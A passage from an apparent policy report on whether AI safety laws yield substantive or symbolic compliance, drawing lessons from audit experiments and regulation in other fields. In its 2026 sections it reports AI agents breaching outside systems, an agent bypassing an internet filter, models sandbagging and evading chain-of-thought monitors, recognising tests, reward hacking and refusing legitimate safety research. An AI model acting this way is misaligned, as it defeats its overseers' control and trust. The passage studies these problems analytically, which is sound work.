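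In several studies in the review, practitioners used existing or expected regulation to persuade executives to pay for their work, sometimes before anyone enforced the rules. A vague law can thus help employees who want to do more, as the threat of GDPR fines helped privacy officers.

### How outsiders have graded the companies

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks set numerical limits on risk or specified which capabilities would make the company pause.

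These grades measure documents, so a company with a poor framework might still be careful in practice, and a company could raise its score just by improving the writing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct. It scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about keeping eight promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half.

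The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so a zero shows a lack of evidence more than a lack of security. Both studies predate the events of 2026.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 are better evidence of substance than any document, because they delayed work the company wanted to do. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path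 to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until August 28.

On September 20, an agent in another training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI also said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI agents probed American government websites.

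Incidents appear to have prompted these pauses. None of the four laws expressly requires a developer to stop training after an incident, and the Hugging Face attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, so its classification would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The law may still have mattered indirectly, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow what its own framework says about such situations.

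The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more closely related to alignment. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. It dropped that plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests apparently changed a decision about a valuable product, which is what a framework is supposed to achieve. But they came after two months of embarrassing incidents, when another failure would have been especially damaging. It is hard to know whether the same results would have stopped the release without those incidents.

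After its models breached three organizations during badly configured evaluations, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

All these pauses show that developers can give up time and money for safety, but not that the models were better aligned afterward. Outsiders know about most of the pauses only because the companies chose to disclose them.

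Independent evaluators working inside the companies could reduce that dependence. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). No law required either pledge. Reputation, rivalry and the hope of influencing future rules are plausible motives, and the recent incidents strengthened each one. The evaluators' value will depend on what they may see and publish, and on whether a company can remove them after an unwelcome report.

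### A voluntary accord and the enforcement so far

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

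The accord's contents resemble the Illinois audit and the controls required by Sarbanes-Oxley, but a developer that ignores the accord risks only criticism, while one that ignores its own framework in California risks a penalty. A company could set up the committee, hire the auditor and truthfully announce that it had done everything it promised, regardless of what the auditor found.

Enforcement of the frontier AI laws has barely begun. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and no penalty under it appears to have been made public. The duties under New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect.

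Authorities have used older, more general laws instead. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general called it the first state lawsuit against the company. The attorney general's complaint relies on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law. In September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

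Florida's case does not depend on a safety framework, so vaguer wording in a framework would not protect OpenAI from it. To win on deception, the state would have to show that the company's statements to users were misleading, and internal warnings and emails can help prove that. As with the false claims of defense contractors, a deception case can punish a developer for misleading people about a risk. It is much less useful against a developer that is honest about a model it does not know how to align.

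## What predicts substance rather than symbols

The six bodies of law differ in who interprets the duty, who checks compliance and whether failures come to light. The table compares them.

| Case | Why the outcome resists measurement | Who interprets the duty | Who checks | Whether failure surfaces later | Main form of decoupling | Best evidence of substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment discrimination law | Hidden motives; no agreed definition of fairness | Employers and their advisers, then courts | Courts and the EEOC, mostly after a complaint | Rarely | Means-ends: programs that run but change little | More women and minorities in management where employers were accountable for goals |
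| Sarbanes-Oxley | Hidden facts; delayed results | The SEC, the PCAOB and the accounting profession | Management, outside auditors and PCAOB inspectors | Often, through restatements | Unclear: a restatement does not show whether employees skipped a control or it did not work | Reported weaknesses help predict restatements and fraud |
| GDPR | Hidden facts; no agreed level of protection | Companies and their advisers, then regulators and courts | National authorities and outside researchers | Sometimes for breaches, rarely for excessive collection | Policy-practice in cookie banners, means-ends in notice and consent | Less cookie syncing and fewer sensitive app permissions |
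| Cybersecurity | Hidden facts; delayed results; no method stops every attack | Bodies that write standards | The organizations themselves, private assessors and prosecutors | Sometimes, through breaches | Both: false self-assessments, and standards with gaps | Fewer insurance claims at certified British organizations |
| New York City's audit law | Hidden use of software; no agreed definition of fairness | The city's agency, though each employer decides whether the law covers it | Auditors whom employers hire, and the city | Rarely | Unclear: most employers publish nothing | Weak: one employer said it avoided the tools in the city |
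| Frontier AI safety laws | No agreed measure; no reliable method | Each developer, in its own framework | Mostly the developer; in Illinois, an auditor from 2028 | Possibly, through incidents | Too early to say | Paused training and a shelved model, though no law expressly required either |

The cases differ in almost every column, so comparing them can suggest what produces substance but cannot test it. For instance, late discovery of failures exposes false reports under Sarbanes-Oxley, but discovery probably has to bring consequences before it changes what companies do. Most companies that later restated their accounts had claimed effective controls, and they fared no worse than the companies that had admitted weaknesses.

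Readers also cannot use the evidence in the last column to rank the laws, because the share of women in management, the amount of cookie syncing and the number of insurance claims measure different things.

Companies also choose most of their own structures, and more careful companies may choose better ones. Ideally, researchers would assign structures at random to separate the effect of a structure from the effect of the kind of company that adopts it.

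### Auditors whom the plants could not choose

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

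The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the system was strict on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no report risked closure. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, an honest audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them, but lost.

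The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to pay for the measurements.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings during unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
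- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had stayed in the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in boiler gases, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they showed compliance without looking too good. The next table gives the share of particle readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

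| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from roughly 29 in every 100 readings to 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported higher pollution under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the program.

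The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The two results are consistent because many plants were far above the limits. For example, biochemical oxygen demand, an indicator of organic waste in water, averaged 191 milligrams per liter at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, against a limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, so an average plant could improve substantially and still break the law. A regulator that counted only how many readings met the limit would have missed most of the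 benefit.

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. A few plants in the ordinary system had extremely high readings, and capping the most extreme values lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty. The fall in pollution was clear for water but not for air.

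Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They expect some to be weak alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat readings. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just when accuracy began to affect the fee, which suggests that this change helped on its own, although that comparison is less secure because it relies on timing.

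The experiment is directly relevant to laws that let a company choose and pay its own auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley, New York City's law and the Illinois AI law do. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed these auditors' incentives. When Congress was considering Sarbanes-Oxley, three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could serve a plant, and auditors there still filed false reports, so rotation alone may not accomplish much.

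Repeat readings are harder to use when the law requires an outcome that cannot be measured. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technology, and a New York official with an employer's data could recalculate an impact ratio. But if two assessors disagree about whether a hospital's security is "reasonable", neither can prove the other wrong by measuring it. A second assessor could still check whether the hospital encrypts its records as it claims.

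### Penalties large enough to justify the effort

More honest reporting would probably have changed little in Gujarat if the regulator had never acted on violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at least once at about a tenth of the plants in the study. It kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and the dirtiest plants appear to have made most of the reductions in pollution.

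Many regulators also rely on organizations' voluntary commitments to regulate themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when organizations keep these commitments, using data from American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of an organization's sense of obligation but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

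This is a problem for a regulator that wants to use self-regulation to reform struggling firms, because those firms' promises are the least reliable. Some may lack money or skilled staff, in which case a threat would not be enough either. An agency could still use past records, accepting self-assessments from firms whose earlier ones had proved accurate and sending outside assessors to the rest. The Defense Department's suspension of CMMC's second phase instead removed the requirement for outside certificates regardless of a firm's record.

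An invented example shows how detection affects a company's choice. The company can spend $20 million on measures that guarantee it achieves the law's purpose, and it is certain to fail without them. If it fails, the regulator detects this with probability *q* and fines it $200 million.

Without the measures, the expected fine is *q* × $200 million. This exceeds the measures' $20 million cost when *q* is above 10 percent. At a *q* of 15 percent, the expected fine is $30 million, so a company that cares only about money will choose the measures and save an expected $10 million.

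Suppose the company could instead spend $1 million on a policy, an officer and an annual report that do nothing to prevent the failure. If the regulator checks whether these measures work, *q* stays at 15 percent. If it accepts them as evidence of compliance, it investigates less and *q* falls to 5 percent. The table gives the company's total expected cost in each case.

| Choice | Regulator examines the structures | Regulator defers to them |
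|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $30 million | $30 million |
| Symbolic structures | $31 million | $11 million |
| Measures that work | $20 million | $20 million |

When a regulator defers to a company's symbolic structures by accepting them as evidence of compliance, those structures become the company's cheapest choice. This happens even if the law and the fine stay the same, and the regulator may be sincere.

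The example so far assumes that spending enough money produces the required outcome. For many vague duties, no known method does so reliably. Suppose the same $20 million lowers the chance of failure only from 100 to 80 percent. At a *q* of 15 percent, it saves the company 0.20 × 0.15 × $200 million, or $6 million in expected fines. The company would therefore expect to lose $14 million by making the effort.

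In general, the spending pays off only if it costs less than the fine multiplied by *q* and by the reduction in the chance of failure. If the spending cut that chance by 20 percentage points, *q* would have to exceed 50 percent. If the regulator could not raise *q* above 15 percent, the fine would have to exceed about $667 million.

Such a fine would usually fall on companies that had tried, since four out of five of them would fail anyway. Courts and legislators might find that unfair and excuse companies that had made a reasonable effort. The regulator would then have to judge effort, and companies could again offer their policies, officers and reports as evidence. Research that makes the measures cheaper or more effective would improve the incentive without this problem.

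Real companies also consider their reputation, their customers and the people they might harm, so some will spend the $20 million even when the fine alone does not justify it. But a company that searches hard for its own failures may create records that investigators can use, which would raise *q*, so some managers will avoid looking.

### Staff with authority and managers who believe in the goal

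Fines affect an organization through the people who work there, and those people may care about the goal for other reasons. In the American workplaces that Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied, diversity programs were more effective when someone was responsible for them. Data protection officers under the GDPR can advise and monitor but cannot veto a product. An organization can easily grant a title and an office, so a better sign of authority is that it gave something up because the officer objected, for example by delaying a product.

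Recoupling can also begin with a policy that an organization adopted for show. Haack and Schoeneborn regard policy-practice decoupling as a stage that organizations can pass through. They cite Tilcsik's 2010 study of a post-communist government agency, *From Ritual to Reality*, along with other work on how symbolic gestures lead people to change their behavior.

*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* suggests that an organization that sets a standard can encourage such a change by examining whether applicants support its goals, training them regularly and bringing them together to exchange experience. Several sustainability standards use farmers' clubs for this purpose. People who share the goal need fewer detailed rules and can find solutions that the standard's writers did not foresee. According to the article, though, training is unlikely to make a purely self-interested firm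 share the goal.

Commitment is harder to study than auditing because researchers cannot easily assign it at random. A review cited in the article reports that decoupling became rare where training had already made an ethics code part of daily work. This finding is close to circular, because a code that governs daily work is no longer decoupled from practice. A stronger test would measure commitment first, then check whether it predicted later results after controlling for the firm's money, skills and previous record. Regulators have less influence over beliefs than over inspections and fines, though they can protect staff who raise objections and require someone with authority to respond.

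### When strict rules work against the goal

One response to companies that evade a vague duty is to write precise rules and enforce them. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen argues that this can secure compliance at the expense of results. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as fair-trade and ecological labels, which producers use to show buyers that they treat workers or the environment well.

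In his account, opacity makes even compliance difficult. Causes are hard to separate and producers' practices vary from place to place, so a newcomer does not know which practices to copy. A firm can therefore break a standard because it overlooks something, does not know how to comply, or expects no one to notice.

Standard setters respond with specific and uniform rules, strong rewards and penalties, and training in "best practices". Each makes compliance easier to achieve or check. But uniform rules work poorly when causes are entangled and conditions vary, and they stop people from using better local solutions.

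Many standards, for example, ban child labor, a clear rule that an inspector can check by looking for children at work. Yet critics of the Fairtrade label report that small farmers feared the ban would reduce family income and therefore their children's chances of going to school. Critics also say that requiring small farmers to join cooperatives worsened exploitation by traditional cocoa bosses. In both examples, a producer could comply fully while the people the rule was meant to help became worse off.

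Wijen suggests that standard setters study a rule's side effects before they fix it, perhaps with simulations or scenarios. In a very poor region, they might find that limiting children's hours and tasks and requiring employers to provide schooling does more good than banning child labor. He also proposes a small set of universal principles with separate versions for different conditions. A standard written for large fishing cooperatives with plenty of data may not suit small fisheries with little data in developing countries.

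The exceptions in these proposals create room for evasion. A farm could claim that local conditions justify an arrangement that merely saves it money. Wijen accepts that the tension between compliance and results can be reduced but not eliminated. His argument is theoretical, and he chose the examples to illustrate it, so they do not show how often strict rules backfire. Earlier studies of sustainability standards had found positive effects, no effects and negative effects.

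Haack and Schoeneborn, who also reject treating both gaps as decoupling, object that Wijen's trade-off is static. They argue that companies and their critics dispute what a goal such as ending child labor requires and revise their understanding of it as they learn. An empty promise can start that discussion. If it does, a regulator that punished every gap between promise and practice might discourage firms from making ambitious promises.

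Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, replies that the two views are compatible. He agrees that symbolic adoption can become real and that goals change. But he doubts that all parties in opaque fields will eventually agree, partly because the same rule allows so many interpretations and partly because their interests may conflict. For example, a firm that wants higher profits may keep avoiding expensive pollution prevention, however often it meets its critics.

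On enforcement, Wijen's argument is stronger than Haack and Schoeneborn's. They show that promises can change practice, but a regulator also has to deal with firms whose promises never do. Short and Toffel's finding about facilities with poor records suggests that such firms are a real problem.

The Gujarat experiment helps show where strictness is safer. Auditing became much stricter there, and pollution fell. The plants' pollution had been hard to determine mainly because auditors had little reason to measure it honestly, and the new checks applied to readings of the pollution itself. Wijen's examples instead involve strict rules about methods, such as whom a farm employs or how farmers organize. He also limits his argument to opaque fields, noting that in athletics, strict drug tests need not interfere with fair competition. A regulator that can measure the result independently therefore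 has less reason to fear his trade-off than one that must prescribe a method and hope it works.

### Companies that changed their methods when results were poor

If nobody knows which method will work, companies have to learn from what happens when they try one. In *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues (2024) compared how four multinationals ran their corporate social responsibility programs, their efforts to benefit society and the environment. They used 81 interviews and 70 reports, news articles and web pages. The companies appear under the pseudonyms SouthMining, NorthMining, WaterCo (a utility) and TobaCo (a tobacco company).

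The researchers looked at initiatives that a company had carried out, such as a partnership with a local community. To judge whether an initiative had worked, they checked whether managers thought it had achieved its purpose and whether the intended beneficiaries, or groups speaking for them, agreed. By this measure, SouthMining and WaterCo had little means-ends decoupling, while NorthMining and TobaCo had a lot.

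SouthMining and WaterCo took what Athanasopoulou and colleagues call an experimental approach. They found out what was happening in particular places and adapted their practices to it. NorthMining and TobaCo aimed for consistency, using information gathered from across the company to standardize what every site did.

In a hypothetical case, a mining company offers job training near all its mines, but few graduates at one mine find work. Under the consistent approach, headquarters confirms that the mine ran the standard course and enrolled enough people. Under the experimental approach, local staff ask the graduates what went wrong, learn that no bus reaches the nearest employers, and spend part of the training budget on transport. This makes the company's program less uniform but more likely to get people into work.

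Differences in outside pressure do not easily explain the results. Interviewees at all four companies ranked regulation as the strongest outside influence, followed by pressure from society and then from competitors. The companies differed more internally. The two experimental companies involved a broad range of people in the work and were confident that it would help the business. At the other two, fewer people took part, and the business reasons for the work were more defensive.

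Athanasopoulou and colleagues suggest that incentives and other formal controls may be enough to get a company to carry out a policy, but that the company may need a supportive culture to learn whether the policy works. This fits the worked example, where a large fine did little when the available measures were unlikely to succeed.

The study is more useful for developing an explanation than for testing it, because four companies are too few to rule out other causes and the explanation was based on those same companies. The comparison between the two mining companies is the most useful because they share an industry, but SouthMining had at least five times as many employees as the other. Perceived success is also a weaker measure than the pollution readings in Gujarat, since a company with friendly local relations may receive more credit than its program deserves. Researchers could test the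 explanation better by following other companies from the start of a program and measuring the results independently.

Management-based regulation leaves some room for the experimental approach, but whether firms use it depends partly on what the inspector asks to see. If the inspector asks only whether each site followed the written plan, a manager who changed the plan for good reasons must explain more than one who kept following a failing plan.

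Athanasopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders find experimentation harder to evaluate. An auditor can quickly confirm that 40 mines run the same training course. If they run 40 different ones, the auditor has to learn why each mine changed its course and whether the evidence supported the change. A company could also describe neglect as local adaptation. A regulator that permits such variation could ask each site to state in advance what result it expects and how it will measure that result, then compare the site's later decisions with its findings.

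## Whether duties to align AI systems would be met in substance

A developer may use one of its own AI models as a research assistant, including on research meant to make later models safer. Suppose a legislature wants to ensure that the assistant never sabotages that research. This requirement would be one clause of an alignment duty, a legal duty to ensure that an AI system pursues its intended aims, or to manage the risk that it does not. The clause is much narrower than "align the model", but it is still hard to word so that documents alone would not satisfy it.

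### What the developer would have to show

A clean record so far would not be enough, because the clause also covers situations nobody has tested, including ones in which the assistant could do serious damage unnoticed. A developer ultimately needs what Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that a model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as favorable, so that among many models given a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one in a hundred is scheming. No regulator can check calibration now, because few companies build such models and nobody can establish for certain which models were scheming.

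All four obstacles to measurement apply to alignment. The developer knows things outsiders do not, such as how it trained the assistant and what went wrong in internal tests. Some failures may appear only later, when the assistant has an opportunity that no test gave it. No known method reliably produces an aligned model. People also disagree about which behavior counts as aligned, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced an example.

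### Tests of behavior and models that recognize them

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for almost exactly the behavior in the clause. Another AI model played the users and the computer system, so that each tested model appeared to be working inside an AI company. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether a person was supervising.

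The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every one in the sample the researchers read was a false alarm. But Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, objecting, for example, to research that would make models less autonomous or contribute directly to their own training. Open refusals still hold up safety research, even though they aren't sabotage. Some people would call them a failure of alignment and others good judgment, and a statute that forbids "undermining" safety research would leave that question to a court.

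Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases, or 36.3 percent when it reasoned in writing first. The rates for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. A lower rate is hard to interpret, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it. When asked directly, both models could distinguish the sabotage tests from real work. They were much worse at this when the simulation used ordinary coding tasks, so they recognized the tests mainly by their subject matter. This is difficult to fix, because a test for sabotage has to include an opportunity for it.

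In a hypothetical case, an evaluator thinks an AI assistant is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy assistant never sabotages anything, while an untrustworthy one sabotages 1 percent of the tasks it believes are real and behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. The evaluator runs 500 tests and finds no sabotage.

| Share of tests the untrustworthy assistant recognizes | Its chance of a clean record | Evaluator's remaining estimate that the assistant is untrustworthy |
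|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | Less than 1% |
| 90% | 61% | 38% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned nothing from 500 tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general, formal argument that a finite set of tests cannot establish whether a model is aligned if its behavior can depend on anything correlated with testing. The model need not be deceptive, because one that has merely become used to the style of test questions looks the same in the tests as one that behaves well strategically.

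Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence and say their study might miss a model that would sabotage research only when it was highly confident it wouldn't be caught. A developer that submitted such a study to a regulator could describe every result accurately without establishing whether its model is aligned.

### Written reasoning and internal states

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads this reasoning might discover that a mistake in code the model wrote was deliberate, which the code alone might not reveal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes such monitoring as potentially far more effective than watching only what a model does and says. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also thought that models' ability to control their written reasoning was then unlikely to pose a major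 risk to monitoring.

The situation had worsened by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes avoided detection on sabotage tasks too. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence that it can do so than that it is inclined to.

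The same document describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But if the flagging system relies partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in that reasoning will receive fewer flags even if its conduct is the same. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, so much of it may be real, but a regulator that saw only the number of flags could not tell whether it was. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

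Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, might eventually supply a measure of alignment. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a particular distinction in a model's internal states. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes work in which probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, and in which many existing safety benchmarks looked distinctly like tests. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that a probe may be responding to the layout of the prompts instead, and that researchers should combine several kinds of measurement. A probe for intended sabotage would be even harder to check, because researchers would first need models they knew intended sabotage.

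### Repairing failures that already have tests

Progress is faster where a good test exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, looked at the scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

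The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose their own methods. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers addressed. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts. In another trial, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

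These results weaken the claim that developers have no reliable way to improve alignment. For a known failure with several good tests, developers can now make measurable improvements at modest cost, and a law could reasonably require them to try. But Chen and colleagues stress that their tests are only proxies for what a model does in use, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. New or rare failures have no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

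When the agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, so a statute that named one benchmark could produce a better score on it and little else. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A developer allowed to retake a required test until it passed could do the same.

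### How honest research can produce a false assurance

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI consider a developer that sincerely wants to know whether its next model is safe and uses AI agents to do much of the research. They argue that the developer could reach a convincing but badly wrong conclusion even if none of the agents is scheming.

Separate pieces of evidence can share the same weakness. Suppose five tests each miss an untrustworthy assistant 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But suppose that in 5 percent of cases the assistant recognizes all five as tests and behaves well. Each test can still have an overall miss rate of 10 percent, yet all five will miss the assistant at least 5 percent of the time, which is 5,000 times as often. Each miss rate is accurate, and the error comes from combining them as if the tests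 were independent. AI agents could make this worse, because agents built from the same model tend to miss the same things.

Training also teaches agents to produce research that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this for alignment, because the errors might be discovered only after a dangerous model is in use.

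The paper uses examples from current systems to support an argument about future ones, and it does not estimate how often such errors would occur. If the argument is right, an alignment duty could fail through means-ends decoupling even if everyone acted in good faith.

### What would push developers toward symbols or substance

Several conditions that favored symbolic structures in other fields are present here. Developers write most of the tests and decide what counts as passing. They also control what outside evaluators can see. Souly and colleagues, for example, could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. Deng and colleagues add that a company controls the terms of any outside evaluation it commissions, so the work is not truly independent. Fines are also a weak incentive to adopt expensive safety measures that may not work.

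There are also reasons to expect more than symbolic compliance. Few companies build frontier models, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted only twelve published policies, few enough for a specialist agency to compare closely. Some technical staff also care about the outcome. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, who was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability in his company's new model and said that monitoring written reasoning had "no good substitute now". Employees who are willing to raise such concerns publicly could also be useful sources for a regulator.

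Developers also have a commercial reason to work on alignment, because customers will not give important tasks to an agent that deletes their files or exceeds its instructions. In studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, teams put more effort into making systems explainable once customers asked for it. But practitioners in many of the studies warned that profit-based arguments tended to produce surface-level compliance. Customers can demand fixes only for problems they notice, and they are unlikely to notice an assistant that misbehaves only on the rare occasions when its inputs suggest that no one is watching.

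Public failures have had some effect. During the pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. But according to Deng and colleagues, AI developers lack the structured incident reviews that other safety-critical industries use to learn from one another's failures.

Organizations seem most likely to comply in substance when customers, employees or the public can see failures. Pressure from these groups is weakest for failures they cannot see, which is where an alignment duty would be needed most.

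### The governance inversion hypothesis

Weak pressure might leave a developer's conduct unchanged. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggests a worse possibility, that more regulation could leave an organization with less control over its AI systems. He describes four ways this might happen:

- Legal, security, ethics and audit departments each get part of the responsibility, so nobody has clear authority to decide.
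- The organization sets up committees and policies that are visible to outsiders but have no power over the system.
- It relies on outside vendors for its AI systems and its compliance tools, and control moves to them.
- Extra reviews and fear of liability slow down the response when something goes wrong.

A committee that nobody listens to leaves practice roughly as it was in ordinary decoupling, but makes it worse under governance inversion. At the developer with the research assistant, for example, an engineer who might once have switched the assistant off when she noticed suspicious behavior might have to wait for four departments to agree under the new arrangements.

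The paper offers six propositions, which Frimpong calls exploratory, for other researchers to test, and it reports no findings about whether inversion occurs. He cites earlier research in which AI governance roles were often advisory and short of resources, which shows that the roles had weak authority but doesn't show that regulation weakened it. A correlation between heavy governance and poor control would also be ambiguous, because the systems that are hardest to control may attract the most rules. A better test would measure how quickly organizations can stop a system, both before and after a new duty takes effect, and compare them with similar organizations outside the law.

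Frimpong expects inversion mainly in banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies that use AI systems built by others. A frontier developer can retrain or shut down its own model, so the loss of control to vendors hardly applies, but divided authority and slow decisions still could. The hypothesis is a reason to ask who can stop the system under any new structure and how quickly they can do it.

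### One clause in five forms

A legislature could write the clause about the research assistant in at least five ways, each of which a developer could satisfy on paper.

| Form of duty | What the clause would require | How a developer could meet it on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve alignment | The assistant must not sabotage safety research | Point out that nobody has detected any sabotage |
| Follow a process | The developer must test for sabotage, record the results and correct problems | Run tests the assistant recognizes, and file the results |
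| Publish a framework | The developer must publish its plan for preventing sabotage, and follow it | Promise only "appropriate" testing |
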